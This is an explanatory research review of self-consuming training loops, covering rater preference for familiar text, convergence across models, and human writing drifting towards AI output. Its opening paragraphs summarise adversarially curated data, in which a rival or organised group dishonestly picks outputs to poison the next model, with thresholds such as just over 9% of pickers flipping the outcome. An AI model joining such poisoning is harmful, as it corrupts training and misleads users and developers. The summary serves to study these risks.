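A rival company or an organised group could pick outputs dishonestly to spoil the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that the loop still moves towards what users like if the dishonest picks are positively correlated with honest tastes, but may move away if the correlation is negative.

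When honest users have only a slight preference, a small group can reverse the outcome. In the original example, where honest users pick A 55% of the time, A's share starts to fall if just over 9% of pickers always choose B, and B takes over after enough rounds.

Reference data limits the damage but doesn't restore the users' choice. If 20% of pickers always choose B and half of the training data is evenly split reference data, A settles at 47% instead of 52.5%. Wei and Zhang found the same in simulated image tests, where real data pulled the outputs back towards itself, not towards what users preferred.

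Honest human choices can also backfire when models train on one another's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two such models, each with its own users. With enough real data, the two models settle at one stable point. But adding curated data for one model can leave either model further from what its users want.

Suppose one model writes captions and another turns them into pictures. Users always pick the more vivid caption, which also tends to be less precise, so their choices raise vividness by 1 unit and lower precision by 1. The image model makes duller pictures from imprecise captions, and when the caption model then trains on those pictures, it loses 2 units of vividness for each unit of precision lost. The users' preference for vivid captions therefore leaves the captions 1 unit less vivid than before.

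Zhang, Wei and Zhang give a numerical example with two models in which users' picks harm the model they use, but with those numbers each round of retraining moves the two models further from the stable point. Their simulation is better evidence of harm to the other model. When the two models influenced each other strongly, more curated data for the first brought it closer to its users' preferences but moved the second further from its own users' preferences.

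### Raters' taste for familiar text

All of these models start from a preference. One preference that could reduce variety on almost any subject is a liking for familiar text.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters favor familiar text. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. They measured familiarity by how likely a base model, one without preference training, would be to write each answer. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The estimated weight on familiarity was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far too large to be due to chance.

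This is good evidence that ratings and familiarity are correlated, but weaker evidence that people like an answer because it is familiar. A clumsy or confusing answer would be both less likely and less helpful, and matching the pairs on correctness doesn't remove that difference.

Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a preference would do in RLHF. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the trained model's probabilities become

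p_trained ∝ (p_base)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the weight on familiarity, and β is now the weight on the penalty for drifting from the base model. Suppose the base model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. When α and β are equal, γ is 2 and the most common joke's share rises to 66%. If β is a quarter as large, γ is 5 and that share rises to 92%, while the rarest joke's share falls to 1%.

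The measured weights can't go directly into this formula because they describe how likely an answer is per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

Preference training doesn't seem to erase a model's variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about two-thirds of the base model's variety. But someone who asks for one joke will still tend to get the most common one.

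### How alike the models' answers are

If many developers train on similar preferences, their models might also become more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. Answers with the same meaning score close to 1, while answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2.

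In 79% of the reported combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the model's answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases in their descriptions of iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt are bound to be fairly similar. Two metaphors about time, one comparing it to a river and the other to a thief, share a subject, a length and a style. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity, but the remainder is smaller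 than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

Counting ideas directly also shows strong concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. When they asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

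Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Genuine human data can therefore be hard to find.

The studies also don't show that votes caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but leave the question open. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly between options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, and traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. That training often includes both people's preferences and examples for the model to copy. In *Fine-Tuning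 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the effect of copying examples on variety depended on the model and the dataset, and some models ended up more varied than the examples.

### Whether people change too

The models of drifting taste also depend on people moving towards what AI produces, and there is some evidence that their writing does. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI could raise the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A writer who wants one good story could therefore judge the same tool differently from a reader who wants a varied collection. The paper also cites Padmakumar and He, who found that essays became less varied when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF.

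Opinions can change as well. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their views on the subject. They also cite a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, which found that AI help changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write.

These studies make the drift plausible, but they concern what people write or believe, while the theory assumes that people pick a style more often after seeing a lot of it. Wei and colleagues cite no field study of such choices as evidence for the drift. The harsher verdicts that Chen and colleagues found in Arena's vote log don't settle the question, because they may reflect higher standards for every answer instead of a growing taste for one style.

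### The links nobody has joined up

There is direct evidence for several links in the loop. JourneyDB shows that users' picks enter datasets. In Meta's test with heart reactions, training on users' reactions changed what a chatbot wrote. The studies of AI-assisted writing show that a model's outputs can change what people write.

The long-run results come only from mathematics and simulated users. These include the findings that one output takes over, that the outcome depends on a head start, and that there is a single stable outcome with enough reference data. Meta's 15 successive versions of its AI characters come closest to repeated rounds with real people. But trained annotators supplied the main reward, so any loss of variety across those versions could have come from the annotators' preferences instead of users' picks.

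A direct test could borrow the design of Music Lab. Researchers would give identical copies of one model to separate groups of users, retrain each copy on its own group's picks for several rounds, and add reference data for only some of the groups. They would also regularly ask every group to choose among the same fixed set of outputs. If the copies diverged while those choices stayed the same, repeated picking alone would explain the divergence. If each group's choices shifted towards outputs like those of its own model, users' tastes would be changing as well.
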